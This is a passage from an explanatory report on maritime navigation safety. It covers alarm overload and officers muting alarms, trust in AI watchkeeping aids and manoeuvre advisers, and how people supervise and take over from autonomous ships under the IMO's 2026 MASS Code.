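Another Lloyd's Register publication, *Alarm overload threatens maritime safety* (2024), reports a 197% increase in alarms on ships over two decades. That figure compares the average open-sea alarm rate on the two new voyages with the 2004 rate. The increase comes almost entirely from the first ship. The second ship's alarm rate was roughly the same as the 2004 rate in open and coastal waters, and about half the 2004 rate in confined waters.

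Schliemann-Haug suggests several reasons for the difference between the two ships. The first left through a long port entrance and met slightly more traffic. It also used the ECDIS and radar settings that company policy required, while the second ship's captain had ordered more relaxed ones. The study cannot separate these effects, but the choice of settings may matter more than the age of the ship.

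The observers made a third count on the first ship as it passed through the Strait of Gibraltar at night. They recorded 163 alarms in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about one a minute, nearly all from ECDIS and radar. Checking each alarm for 30 seconds would have taken an officer half the passage. When asked how many alarms there had been, the two officers on watch guessed between 50 and 70. They had relied mainly on the view from the windows while a quartermaster went round muting the alarms.

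Schliemann-Haug concludes that these officers had abandoned the alarm system "with good reason". This may not have been disuse in the strict sense, because four people were keeping watch in good visibility and the alarms might not have helped them. By contrast, the officer in the opening example had muted her alarm although nobody else was there to keep lookout while she read the chart.

Some officers silence alarms they have no reason to doubt, because the noise itself is a hazard. The captain of one of the world's ten largest cruise ships reported in a letter to the researchers that 2,748 audible navigation alarms had sounded in 14 days, or 196 a day. The most frequent one warned that the ship was leaving its planned corridor, which had to be narrow and run all the way to the pier. During arrivals, this alarm went off every 10 or 15 seconds. It sounded on 12 displays, slightly out of step,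 and the helmsman could not always hear orders. The captain wrote that putting tape over the loudspeaker had once been about the only way to make the alarms quieter.

Better explanations of the alarm would not help that captain, who knew exactly why it was sounding.

### What officers say about silencing alarms

The Shipowners' Club, a marine insurer, surveyed seafarers in 2017 and 2018 with help from psychologists at Royal Holloway, University of London, and from InterManager, which represents ship managers. Maritime Professional's *Survey* (2019) reports that 89% of respondents thought false alarms were a problem, and that 45% of respondents, including 60% of third officers, agreed that frequent alarms are often silenced. The question about silencing was about general practice, so the answers do not show how many respondents silenced alarms themselves.

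A closer measure of disuse is that 24% of respondents said they never or seldom engaged the bridge navigational watch alarm because of concerns about frequent false alarms. This alarm checks that the officer of the watch is awake and able to act. Many versions sound if she doesn't press a button at intervals. The alarm does not detect other ships, so the result is only indirect evidence about collision alarms. Most of the survey's respondents were masters or senior officers.

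The British and Danish marine accident investigation agencies, MAIB and DMAIB, found something similar when they studied ECDIS. Investigators interviewed 155 users and watched crews use it on 31 ships in European waters, according to MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021). In a joint statement on DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* page, the heads of the two agencies said that most of the automatic warning functions were hard to use and too coarse for pilotage waters, where a ship is close to land or shallows. They said the resulting false alarms "eroded confidence in the automated warning", and most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts.

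The ECDIS interviews are the most direct support from ships for the idea that false alarms make operators lose confidence in a system and then stop using it. They are limited as evidence about collision avoidance because many of the alarms concerned shallow water and charted dangers, not other vessels. They also took place after ECDIS had been in service for nearly two decades, so they cannot show whether false alarms in the first weeks did the most harm.

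The full study, *ECDIS Application and Usability*, reports that some officers coped with the alarms by disabling or silencing them, and others by routinely accepting them without investigating. The investigators thought that either might work in a buoyed channel, with a pilot aboard and everyone looking out of the windows. In coastal and open waters, a lone officer is more likely to be looking away from the display, so an audible alarm is more useful, and there are fewer alarms to annoy her. The investigators therefore found it difficult to understand why officers disabled or ignored alarms there too.

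Officers may have come to distrust the alarm in harbour and kept distrusting it at sea, which Lee and See would call trust of low specificity. A simpler explanation is that someone turns the alarm off for the harbour and nobody turns it back on.

Changing the settings takes effort and knowledge. Users in the study faced complex menus and company instructions prescribing particular settings, and some alarms sounded regardless of the settings. More recent evidence also points to poor configuration. MarineLink reports that NorthStandard, another marine insurer, examined a year of ECDIS assessments from almost 120 members. Admiralty (2026) lists misunderstood or wrongly configured alarm settings among the recurring problems, and notes that wrong depth settings can make alarms sound too often.

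Distrust of the alarms did not always extend to the data that trigger them. The British and Danish investigators found that some users took the CPA and TCPA calculated from AIS at face value when judging the risk of collision. These figures were usually accurate, and the users no longer considered where they came from. One cruise-ship officer thought probably everyone used AIS more than they should.

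Schliemann-Haug's team questioned 30 bridge officers and 35 engine-room watchkeepers on 15 ships. Although 40% said that there were too many alarms, 84% said that all or most of the alarms were really useful. But when asked about the ten most typical alarms, they said that, on average, only 29% required an action such as operating a valve, and that they read and quickly forgot 23%.

MarineLink reports that many of the alarms in the 2026 study had little or no operational value, which is hard to reconcile with that 84%. People may call an alarm useful because they want to have it in an emergency, even if they rarely learn anything from it on an ordinary day. Some may also have been guarded because, as Schliemann-Haug warns, seafarers with insecure jobs may not feel able to answer honestly.

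### Alarms in accident reports

British and Danish investigators carried out the ECDIS study because of a series of groundings since 2008 in which crews had disabled alarms or used unsuitable safety settings. The investigators' statement about false alarms and lost confidence is based on that later study and does not establish why any particular crew turned off its alarms.

MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) looks at the watch alarm. MAIB had completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts (in which a ship strikes something other than another ship) since the rules first required a watch alarm in 2009. In 20 of them, the officer had been alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, or someone had disabled the watch alarm, or both. MAIB lists factors that these cases shared, including small crews, falsified records and a view of the alarm as an unnecessary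 nuisance, but it does not blame false alarms. An officer who has to keep resetting a watch alarm can find it a nuisance even when it works perfectly.

The 20 cases do not show how much danger a disabled watch alarm adds. If about a quarter of seafarers seldom turn the alarm on, as the Shipowners' Club survey suggests, it will be off in a fair number of accidents even if disabling it does not make accidents more likely. Estimating the added danger would also require knowing how often the alarm is off on ships that arrive safely.

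Crews can also miss an alarm for reasons unrelated to trust. Before the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground, an alarm signalled that the ship had lost its satellite position. According to Schliemann-Haug's summary of a 2002 paper by Lützhöft and Dekker, the alarm sounded only once, with a noise like a digital wristwatch, and nobody noticed it.

Investigators often recommend changes well beyond the equipment. For example, MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) advised the ship's owner to review the number of watchkeepers on its vessels because of fatigue, and to improve its guidance on ECDIS and lookouts.

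The same pattern appears in a much larger set of accidents. In September 2026 the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, published *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward*, a report on how technology affects seafarers that includes a review of 471 maritime casualties between 2005 and 2025. According to The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026), the reviewers identified technology as the direct cause in only 35 cases, and found failures of safety management in 89% of those and inadequate resources in 77%.

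One report found that technology-related accidents more often involved people misusing, misunderstanding or ignoring a system than hardware failure. Its published summary does not separate the three, so it does not show how many crews had ignored a warning. The report also found that seafarers do not resist new technology as such. Their complaints include excessive alarms, inconsistent displays and too little time to learn the equipment.

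### How the IMO ranks alerts

The IMO has tried to make important alarms stand out. Its approach, called bridge alert management, uses "alert" as the general word and divides alerts into four priorities. Schliemann-Haug quotes the definitions from the IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators* of 2009:

- An emergency alarm means immediate danger to human life or to the ship, and calls for immediate action.
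- An alarm means that the crew must pay attention and act at once to keep the ship safe.
- A warning needs no immediate action, but the condition may become hazardous if nobody acts.
- A caution has the lowest priority, and needs more than ordinary attention.

A ship on a collision course fits the definition of an alarm, while the IMO classes an approaching waypoint as a warning. Under the bridge alert management standard, each situation should also raise no more than one alert, where practicable, and messages should help the officer decide what to do. For example, if a power failure disables several instruments, the officer should hear one alert about what she can no longer do instead of one from each instrument.

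The number of possible alarms grew as manufacturers connected bridge systems to one another. In a 2008 paper that Schliemann-Haug cites, Baldauf and others counted the different alarms each arrangement could produce. A stand-alone AIS set had 24 and a stand-alone ECDIS had 44. Connecting an ARPA to both raised the number to 108. A complete integrated navigation system had 173, although the IMO required only 48 on the bridge.

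Both passenger ships in the 2024 study complied with the standard, but one still had more than 40 alarms an hour in confined waters. Part of the problem was that the officers did not use the ranking. None of those interviewed distinguished alarms from warnings, even after the researchers explained the terms. To them, anything that made an annoying noise and flashed was an alarm. One experienced chief mate said the ECDIS alert for crossing a charted area had no value and that everyone on board had become numb to it.

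The rules also set no limit on false alarms. The international test standard for this equipment contains no objective measure of nuisance alerts and does not specify how many alerts an officer can manage per hour. European rules for large aeroplanes are stricter and require designers to minimise false and nuisance alerts, because crews who get too many may ignore a real one.

Even if officers learned the four priorities, they could not use them to decide which collision alarms to believe, because the priorities reflect how serious and urgent a danger would be, not how likely it is to be real. An alarm for a ferry that will turn at its usual buoy gets the same priority as one for a ship that will hold its course. Reducing the number of low-priority sounds would make collision alarms easier to hear but no more accurate.

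### AI watchkeeping aids

Some shipping companies now give their officers an additional watchkeeping aid that uses artificial intelligence. These products can merge camera, radar and other inputs into a short summary of the traffic. Seaspan uses one, made by Orca AI, on container ships it manages. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that Torsten Pedersen, then at Seaspan, expanded the system from limited trials to 100 ships.

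Pedersen says Seaspan saw immediate safety improvements. His team ashore used the system's data to study how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure, gave captains feedback and discussed risky patterns with local pilots. Orca AI's chief executive, Yarden Gross, says the product will take over tedious tasks but will not replace seafarers. Both have an interest in the product, since Gross sells it and Pedersen is a prominent advocate of it.

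The improvements Pedersen describes also do not depend on officers trusting the alerts, because managers could learn from the recorded tracks even if every officer on board had muted the system.

The article gives no false-alarm rate. To judge whether officers are likely to keep using such an aid, one would want to know how many alerts it gives per watch, what share of them require action, how an ARPA performs in the same encounters, and how often officers mute the aid after a month and after a year.

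In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (2026), Tsipursky worries that young officers will accept the system's conclusions and lose practice at reaching their own, which is the opposite problem to disuse. He proposes an exercise in which the aid gives a reassuring summary and the instructor then contradicts it with an observation. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy, say what evidence would settle it and decide when to call the master. An instructor could reverse the exercise to counter disuse by giving a trainee several false alerts and then a similar true one.

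Developers could also learn why officers reject an aid by watching them use it. In *Have we really closed the gap?* (2026), a column for the Nautical Institute, Shamoun describes a recent project that set out to design maritime technology around its users. When seafarers tried the product in a simulator, the engineers developing it were not there.

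## Why officers reject manoeuvre advice that comes without reasons

An officer may plan to turn to starboard to avoid another ship when an advisory system recommends slowing down instead. She then has to decide whether she or the system has missed something. Few researchers have studied this decision on a ship's bridge, so some of the best evidence again comes from air traffic control.

### How a planner chooses a manoeuvre

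Engineers call the software that works out the advice a planner. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, describe a common kind, which repeats four steps every five seconds:

1. Simulate a set of candidate manoeuvres, each with a fixed change of course, speed or both.
2. Predict where the other ships will go in the meantime.
3. Give each candidate a cost for every objective, such as avoiding a collision, obeying the COLREGs and keeping to the planned course and speed.
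4. Add up each candidate's costs and pick the candidate with the lowest total.

The designers decide how heavily each objective counts, and therefore how large a detour is worth a given reduction in risk.

Suppose a ferry is crossing from starboard, so own ship has to keep clear. The planner compares three candidates, with invented costs:

| Candidate | Collision risk | Breach of the COLREGs | Deviation from the route | Total |
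|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 80 | 30 | 0 | 110 |
| Turn 30 degrees to starboard | 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Slow to half speed | 10 | 0 | 25 | 35 |

The planner recommends the turn that the officer also had in mind. Then the radar picks up a faint echo in the water the ship would turn into. The collision cost of the turn rises from 5 to 60, bringing its total cost to 75, so the planner now recommends slowing down.

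This advice is good if the echo is an unlit fishing boat that the officer hasn't noticed, but mistaken if it is a rain shower. The costs and the track on her screen are the same in both cases. If she always accepts the planner's advice, she will slow down for rain, but if she rejects it whenever she can't see the reason for it, she will turn towards the fishing boat.

The track also doesn't show how close the decision was. An echo that added only 16 to the cost of the turn would still have changed the advice, by a margin of one point.

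### Nineteen navigators and a manoeuvre adviser

Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, tested a system of this type called Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. When another vessel comes inside the CPA and TCPA limits, AIM displays a main suggestion for a new course or speed and some alternatives. The officer can play each suggestion forward to see where the ships would end up if the other vessels held their course and speed.

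Wärtsilä did not give the researchers the details of AIM's algorithms, saying only that AIM takes account of the COLREGs, the risk of grounding and statistics on how ships normally behave. It is therefore unclear whether AIM adds up costs as in the example above.

The 19 participants were all Swedish men. Seven were fourth-year students, and the others included ships' officers, pilots and instructors. They worked in a bridge simulator at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, usually in groups of three, with each person in charge of one of the scenario's three ships. The three scenarios each lasted about 25 minutes and were set in calm weather and good visibility. Participants had AIM in only some runs. The researchers set its limits at 0.5 miles and 24 minutes so that suggestions would appear from the start. Before each run, participants wrote down what they planned to do and what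 they expected the other ships to do.

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each group for about an hour. Participants whose plans had differed from AIM's suggestions early in a scenario strongly criticised the suggestions and soon dismissed the system. Some thought it potentially dangerous. Participants whose plans had matched early on seemed more tolerant of later mismatches. Participants called AIM a "black box" several times, said they would hesitate to trust it, and wanted to know how and why it produced its suggestions.

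This resembles the experiments in which early errors did lasting damage to trust, although here the supposed error was only a difference of opinion. But the finding comes from group interviews held after all three scenarios. Weber and colleagues do not report how many people reacted in each way, and they did not assign some participants to see mismatches early and others late. People who disliked AIM for some other reason may have remembered the early mismatches best.

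Participants' recorded actions suggest a milder reaction. In 11 of the 29 cases where AIM was available, the participant probably departed from the written plan to follow one of AIM's suggestions. In 16 cases AIM had no visible influence, and the other two were unclear. Most participants also said they would like to use the system at sea. The group may have been unusually receptive, since 15 of the 19 had said beforehand that they felt positive about this kind of decision support, and none had felt negative.

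Many of the mismatches were about timing. Of 55 written plans, 17 were almost the same as AIM's main suggestion, and 23 involved the same type of manoeuvre, possibly made later and with a larger change of course or speed. Only 15 had little or nothing in common with it. AIM suggests a small turn early if the TCPA limit is long, and a larger turn later if it is short. The researchers set the limit to 24 minutes, so a participant who thought a suggestion came too early was partly disagreeing with that choice.

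It is unclear whether any officers now use AIM at sea. In April 2022 it was not yet on sale, and Wärtsilä was adding it as an extra menu to a test version of its ECDIS. Wärtsilä's undated article *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation* reports that only ports had deployed it, to manage vessel traffic, and that it might later be connected to ECDIS. Weber and colleagues found that other manoeuvre advisers had fared no better; NAVDEC, the first on the market, had shown no sign of activity since 2019. So there is little evidence on how officers treat such advice after months of use.

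### A route with no reasons

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) reports a Norwegian experiment in which participants had less information than AIM provides. Seven final-year deck-officer students, all with at least two years at sea, were asked to imagine that they were in charge of eight ships from a control centre ashore. When a ship needed attention, the student went to its simulated bridge and had at least a minute before it had to manoeuvre. A dotted red line on the chart showed a suggested route, which the autopilot would follow unless the student took over.

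The students believed the routes came from an AI, but an experienced navigator had drawn them in advance. In four of the eight scenarios, the route avoided a collision but was clearly not the best available.

On scales from 0 to 100, the students gave the system an average of 58 for trustworthiness and 59 for how easy it was to understand how it reached its suggestions. They gave only 44 for how comfortable they would feel relying on it for critical decisions. In interviews, they said they could usually work out the reason for a route from the traffic and the COLREGs, but five found this much harder when the route took account of more than one ship.

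In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The suggested route passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but students thought that it turned to port and passed ahead of both. The route was one of the poorer ones, so a student who rejected it would have made the right decision for the wrong reason.

Madsen and colleagues do not report how often the students overrode the routes, and they had no comparison group that saw the same routes with reasons. The ratings therefore can't show that anyone rejected a route because it came without reasons. All seven students thought a system like this would be helpful, though they did not always agree with it.

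### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Experiments with air traffic controllers have tested more directly whether people reject advice because it differs from what they would have done. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, gave 16 professional controllers advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solutions. Controllers accepted advice that matched their own strategy more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

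When advice was based on controllers' own solutions but they believed it came from a machine, they still rejected 25% of it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* tested three possible reasons with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. The controllers might solve the same problem differently on different days or be biased against machines, or the display might not have made the advice clear enough.

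To measure consistency, the researchers had each controller solve the same conflict four times, with the repeats hidden among other scenarios. Two aircraft were flying at right angles, and the controller had to decide which to turn and whether to send it behind or in front of the other. Seven controllers always sent the aircraft they turned behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. Their stated preferences were also unreliable. Seven controllers always had aircraft A pass behind aircraft B, but when the researchers asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that solution.

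Controllers' inconsistency alone could produce a rejection rate of 25%. Suppose a controller solves a conflict in her usual way three times out of four, and accepts advice only when it matches what she would do at that moment. She will reject her own usual solution a quarter of the time, even if she doesn't distrust machines. Some of the "replays" in the original experiment were also averages of several solutions, so a few controllers may have been shown a solution they had never used in exactly that form.

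The test for bias against machines was inconclusive. Researchers gave five experienced controllers identical advice, attributing it sometimes to a human controller and sometimes to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so there were too few rejections to compare. However, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own.

The nine trainees found the advice easier to understand when a fuller diagram showed which speeds and headings were safe, but the diagram made no difference to how often they accepted it. They accepted 78% of the advice that matched their own style and 67% of the advice that did not, a difference of only two suggestions out of 18.

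### Disagreement and opacity

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, treat agreement and understanding as separate dimensions. An officer can understand exactly why a planner recommends a turn and still prefer her own plan, or follow advice she doesn't understand because it matches what she already planned to do. The table applies these two dimensions to a ship's officer.

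| | She can't see the reasons | She can see the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The advice matches her plan | She probably accepts it, even if the planner chose it for a bad reason | She accepts it and can check the reasoning |
| The advice differs from her plan | She can't tell whether she or the planner has missed something | She can compare the two plans, and may still reject the advice |

In the AIM trials, some participants whose ship had to hold its course and speed under the COLREGs could not see why AIM suggested a manoeuvre at all. In one scenario, AIM was actually suggesting that they hold course for at least 15 minutes and turn only if the other ships had still not acted. AIM also displayed a full circle as an emergency option without labelling it as one, and some participants took it for an ordinary recommendation. A label would probably have cleared up both misunderstandings, because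 the participants did not really disagree with the advice.

In a study by Jose and colleagues, four experienced officers watched a planner's proposals on video, with short explanations of why it selected them over the alternatives. In a scenario with two ships approaching head-on, three of the four disagreed with the proposal and declined it, even though they had seen the explanation. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs, but the planner had no way to negotiate with them.

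Westin, Borst and colleagues ran a larger experiment, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, that separately varied how well the advice matched controllers' habits and how much of it was explained. They tested 34 Italian and Swedish controllers and analysed the results for 32. The advice followed the controller's own habits, the habits of the whole group, or a calculated best solution that ignored both. It appeared as a plain line, with a diagram of the safe headings and speeds, or with the diagram and a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

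The controllers' responses depended partly on whose habits the advice followed, but not always in the expected direction. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed more with advice based on their own or their group's habits than with the calculated solution. In one Italian scenario, they preferred the calculated solution to advice based on their own habits. Most controllers had been inconsistent in the earlier session, and the researchers had only six examples of how each one handled a given conflict, so some of the personal advice may not have reflected the controller's habits well.

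More information had no overall effect on acceptance or agreement, and sometimes it seemed to reduce them. It showed controllers how much their preferred distance between aircraft differed from the one the advice aimed for. In one Swedish scenario, the calculated solution kept the aircraft about 10.5 nautical miles apart. With the fullest explanation, controllers who usually kept a similar distance changed it by a median of about 1 mile, and the others by more than 3. The explanation showed what the advice would achieve, but not why 10.5 miles was better than the distance they usually chose.

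Cocchioni and colleagues, who worked on the same project, conclude that people have little need for explanations when a system does what they would have done. They expect explanations to help most when a person disagrees with the system and does not understand why it made its choice. An explanation may then persuade her, or show her that she was right to reject the advice.

### When disagreement looks like error

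An officer will find advice harder to assess afterwards than an alarm. If she rejects the advice and nothing happens, her own plan worked, but the planner's might have worked as well. The COLREGs often permit more than one solution, such as a turn or a reduction in speed, so two plans can both be sound. With no better evidence, she may judge the planner by how often it agrees with her.

This measure is unfair to a planner that is better than she is. In a simplified case, every encounter has two possible manoeuvres and only one is right. The officer chooses correctly 90% of the time and the planner 95%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

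0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

If the officer counts every disagreement as the planner's mistake, she will think the planner is right 86% of the time, and so less reliable than she is. Scored this way, even a perfect planner would get only 90%, because it would disagree with her in the 10% of cases where she is wrong, while a planner that copied all her mistakes would get 100%.

When the two disagree, the planner is right about 68% of the time (0.095 out of 0.14). But a newcomer doesn't know how good the planner is. If she assumes it is right 70% of the time, the same calculation gives a 79% chance that she is right and the planner is wrong. Rejecting the advice is reasonable given that assumption, but it gives her no evidence that the assumption is wrong.

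This may be why early agreement mattered to the participants in the AIM trials. In 15 of 55 cases, the participant's plan had little or nothing in common with the system's main suggestion. At that rate, more than a quarter of new users would disagree with the system in their first encounter, before they had any reason to think well of it.

More experienced people may be harder to persuade. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), a review of 16 papers, describes a comparison of two controllers. One was very consistent and accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the review also cites research in which experienced controllers were more consistent,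 which would give them firmer expectations that advice could contradict.

According to the same review, making a planner imitate its user would raise acceptance but could also reproduce the user's mistakes and encourage too much trust. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest starting with advice close to the operator's own style and moving gradually towards better solutions as trust develops. They did not test such a system in their experiment.

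### The case for the officers

Officers often have good reasons to reject a planner's advice. Like a CPA alarm, AIM assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed. An officer who knows where a ferry usually turns can therefore reasonably ignore advice to avoid it, provided she leaves time to act if it doesn't turn.

The assumption that the other ship will carry straight on can also fail because of the advice itself. In one of the AIM scenarios, a ship called Alpha was overtaking Charlie, with land to starboard, while Bravo approached head-on from 12 miles away. AIM's main suggestion on Alpha's bridge was a turn to port. On Bravo's bridge it was a turn to starboard, as the COLREGs require in a head-on meeting. Each suggestion assumed that the other ship would not turn, so if both officers had followed the advice, the ships might have ended up on crossing courses.

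Only one participant had considered Alpha's port turn. Weber and colleagues think the turn was defensible, because it kept the ship away from land and Bravo was still far off. But most of the people in charge of Alpha seem to have relied on Bravo's officer to see that the other two ships had land beside them and to turn far enough to give them room. AIM did not take this into account. Participants described such awareness of how one ship's actions affect the others as part of good seamanship, and all agreed that AIM lacked it. The COLREGs require officers to act with regard to good seamanship but do not define it.

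AIM's makers intended it for the open sea, and the scenarios may have gone beyond what it was designed to handle. Participants said they would use it less in heavy traffic, where they preferred the radar and the view from the window.

However, their confidence in their own judgement was not entirely justified. Of 109 predictions about what another ship would do, 48 were right, 19 were roughly right and 42 were wrong, although each scenario had only three ships. Some participants also misread the COLREGs, thinking that a ship was overtaking them and had to keep clear when it was crossing and they had to give way.

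None of the wrong predictions led to a dangerous situation. Participants kept broadly to their original plans in 51 of 58 cases and made small adjustments as the other ships moved. Weber and colleagues did not test how often it would have been right to assume that every ship would hold its course, so their results can't show whether the navigators predicted the traffic better than AIM did.

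## Trust and late intervention on autonomous ships

An officer who rejects a planner's advice can keep steering the ship herself. On an autonomous ship the software is already steering, so a supervisor who disagrees with it has to take control while the ship still has room to turn.

### Approving a manoeuvre or taking over

Designers can have the system wait for the supervisor to approve a planned manoeuvre, or have it announce the manoeuvre and carry it out after a set time unless she stops it. If she hesitates, the ship stays on its collision course under the first design, and under the second it carries out the manoeuvre even if the plan is bad. The Norwegian students who supervised eight simulated ships used the second design.

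In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 32 gamers and navigators each had to intervene twice in a simulator. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to detect the event and take over without a prompt. False alarms directly threaten the first kind of intervention, because the supervisor may not believe the alert that starts it. The second kind fails if the supervisor assumes that no alert means no danger.

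### The 2026 code

In May 2026, the IMO adopted an international standard for the supervisor's duties, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The code is voluntary for now, and Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version.

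Under the code, every autonomous ship has a human master, who may work ashore if nobody is on board. Supervisors should be able to interpret the system's output, check its decisions and override it. The override should be simple to use, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it controls. Designers should also limit the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones.

The code also gives the supervisor "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control, but doesn't specify how long ample time is. An immediate override is little use to someone who needs three minutes to work out what is happening. Rule 8 of the COLREGs, which *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* reproduces, also requires any action to avoid a collision to be "made in ample time" if circumstances allow. The supervisor therefore has to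 understand the situation, and the ship has to turn, within the same few minutes.

The code leaves much of this for companies and national authorities to work out. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the classification society ABS, argues that the industry still pays too little attention to how people will supervise autonomous systems and intervene in them, and that it has no common benchmark for autonomous navigation.

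### Trust while the ship manoeuvres

Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, studied how seafarers' trust changes during one encounter. Twenty-six captains, officers and pilots watched a simulated bulk carrier meet a container ship crossing from starboard, so the bulk carrier had to keep clear. The researchers told them that the bulk carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was steering it according to a script.

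In the first part of the experiment, the bulk carrier turned at the normal time, once to starboard and once to port. In the second part, it turned to starboard both times, once early and once at the last feasible moment. It never collided. After each run, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had trusted the ship at five stages: at the start, during routine sailing, while it chose its manoeuvre, while it carried it out, and at the end.

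Trust rose slightly during routine sailing, fell while the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered by the end. The average ratings for the five stages all lay between 3.62 and 3.94, a range of about a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation, although Song and colleagues call the fall sharp.

They analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model, which separates effects common to everyone from lasting differences between individuals:

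trust rating = average + effects of stage, manoeuvre and background + the participant's own tendency + unexplained variation

The table gives the main results. F compares the variation a factor accounts for with the remaining variation, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the factor had no effect.

| Factor | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the encounter | 2.84 | 0.024 |
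| Direction and timing of the manoeuvre | 5.12 | 0.002 |
| Whether the effect of stage depended on the manoeuvre | 0.73 | 0.725 |

The stage, the manoeuvre and the participants' recorded backgrounds together explained about 34% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the differences between individuals raised this to 77%, so those differences explained more than the other three factors combined.

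Changes in trust over the five stages did not differ significantly between the kinds of run, although one would expect a bad manoeuvre to lower trust from the moment the ship selected it. This may be because participants gave all five ratings after the run, when they knew what the ship had done. Someone who had just watched it turn to port could give a lower rating even for her initial trust.

Participants trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard at the normal time than when it turned to port (p < 0.001). Their lower trust in the port turn was reasonable because that turn violated the COLREGs. Song and colleagues conclude that very early and last-moment turns also lowered trust. The average ratings point that way, but they report only the contrast between port and starboard as significant. Participants also saw the normally timed turns first, so the order could explain part of the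 difference.

If early turns do lower trust, designers must weigh that loss against the extra time an early turn gives the supervisor to step in when something goes wrong.

### What seafarers say about autonomy

Participants in that experiment could only watch, so it cannot show whether a fall in trust would have made them take over. Surveys of seafarers have the same limitation.

For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) recruited seafarers and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at chart and AIS pictures of a simple encounter and described what they would do. They then saw the recommendation of a "maritime assistant", with scores showing how much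 speed and rudder had contributed to it. A second, more crowded encounter followed.

Respondents' trust in the assistant was close to neutral, with a median answer of 3 on a five-point scale to positive statements about it. Trust did not differ significantly between the two encounters. Respondents mostly disagreed (a median of 2) that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant's advice.

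The respondents had little to change, so what looks like disuse may not be. Their own answers were generally right, and the researchers had made the advice correct every time. A better test would count how many people with a wrong initial answer corrected it using the assistant's advice.

Norwegian seafarers sound more worried. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology analysed free-text answers from 1,009 captains and mates and found 12 areas of concern, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*. Many doubted the technology was reliable enough, wanted a manual override or asked who would deal with an emergency. One did not want to meet an autonomous ship in four-metre waves if it did not take the bad-weather route that crews use.

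Aalberg was surprised to find that many respondents worried most about losing their own skills. One complained about too much reliance on automation, saying that crews were getting lazy because they expected an alarm for everything.

An earlier article by Norwegian SciTech News reports that bridge officers trust autopilots and similar systems because they can switch them on and off when they choose. If the same is true of autonomous ships, an override that works well might make supervisors more willing to let the system run without intervening.

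All this evidence is about attitudes. Neither survey recorded anyone taking control of a ship or failing to do so, and a captain who writes that automation needs constant human oversight might intervene all the time or hardly ever. Records from real ships would be more informative, because researchers could compare what supervisors say with what they do. The code recommends keeping logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct a ship's automated decisions and any remote operation.

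### What doubt costs in time

Suppose two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each. They close at 30 knots, or half a mile a minute, so an alert at 6 miles leaves 12 minutes before they meet. A supervisor who spends 4 minutes checking the alert uses up 2 of the 6 miles.

If her ship then turns and the other holds its course and speed, they pass at this distance:

passing distance = distance when the ship turns × sin(half the angle of the turn)

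The formula assumes equal speeds and ignores the time the ship takes to turn. The table shows how far the ship has to turn to pass one mile away.

| Delay after the alert | Distance left | Time left | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 miles | 12 minutes | 19 degrees |
| 4 minutes | 4 miles | 8 minutes | 29 degrees |
| 7 minutes | 2.5 miles | 5 minutes | 47 degrees |
| 10 minutes | 1 mile | 2 minutes | 180 degrees |

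The first few minutes of delay do fairly little harm. The COLREGs call for a turn large enough for the other ship to notice easily, so she might well have chosen 30 degrees anyway. After 4 minutes of checking, that turn still takes her ship past at a mile, compared with about a mile and a half without the delay. After 7 minutes she would need a much larger turn, and after 10 the ship would have to turn around and head away from the other ship. The other ship should also turn to starboard, which would help, but she can't count on it.

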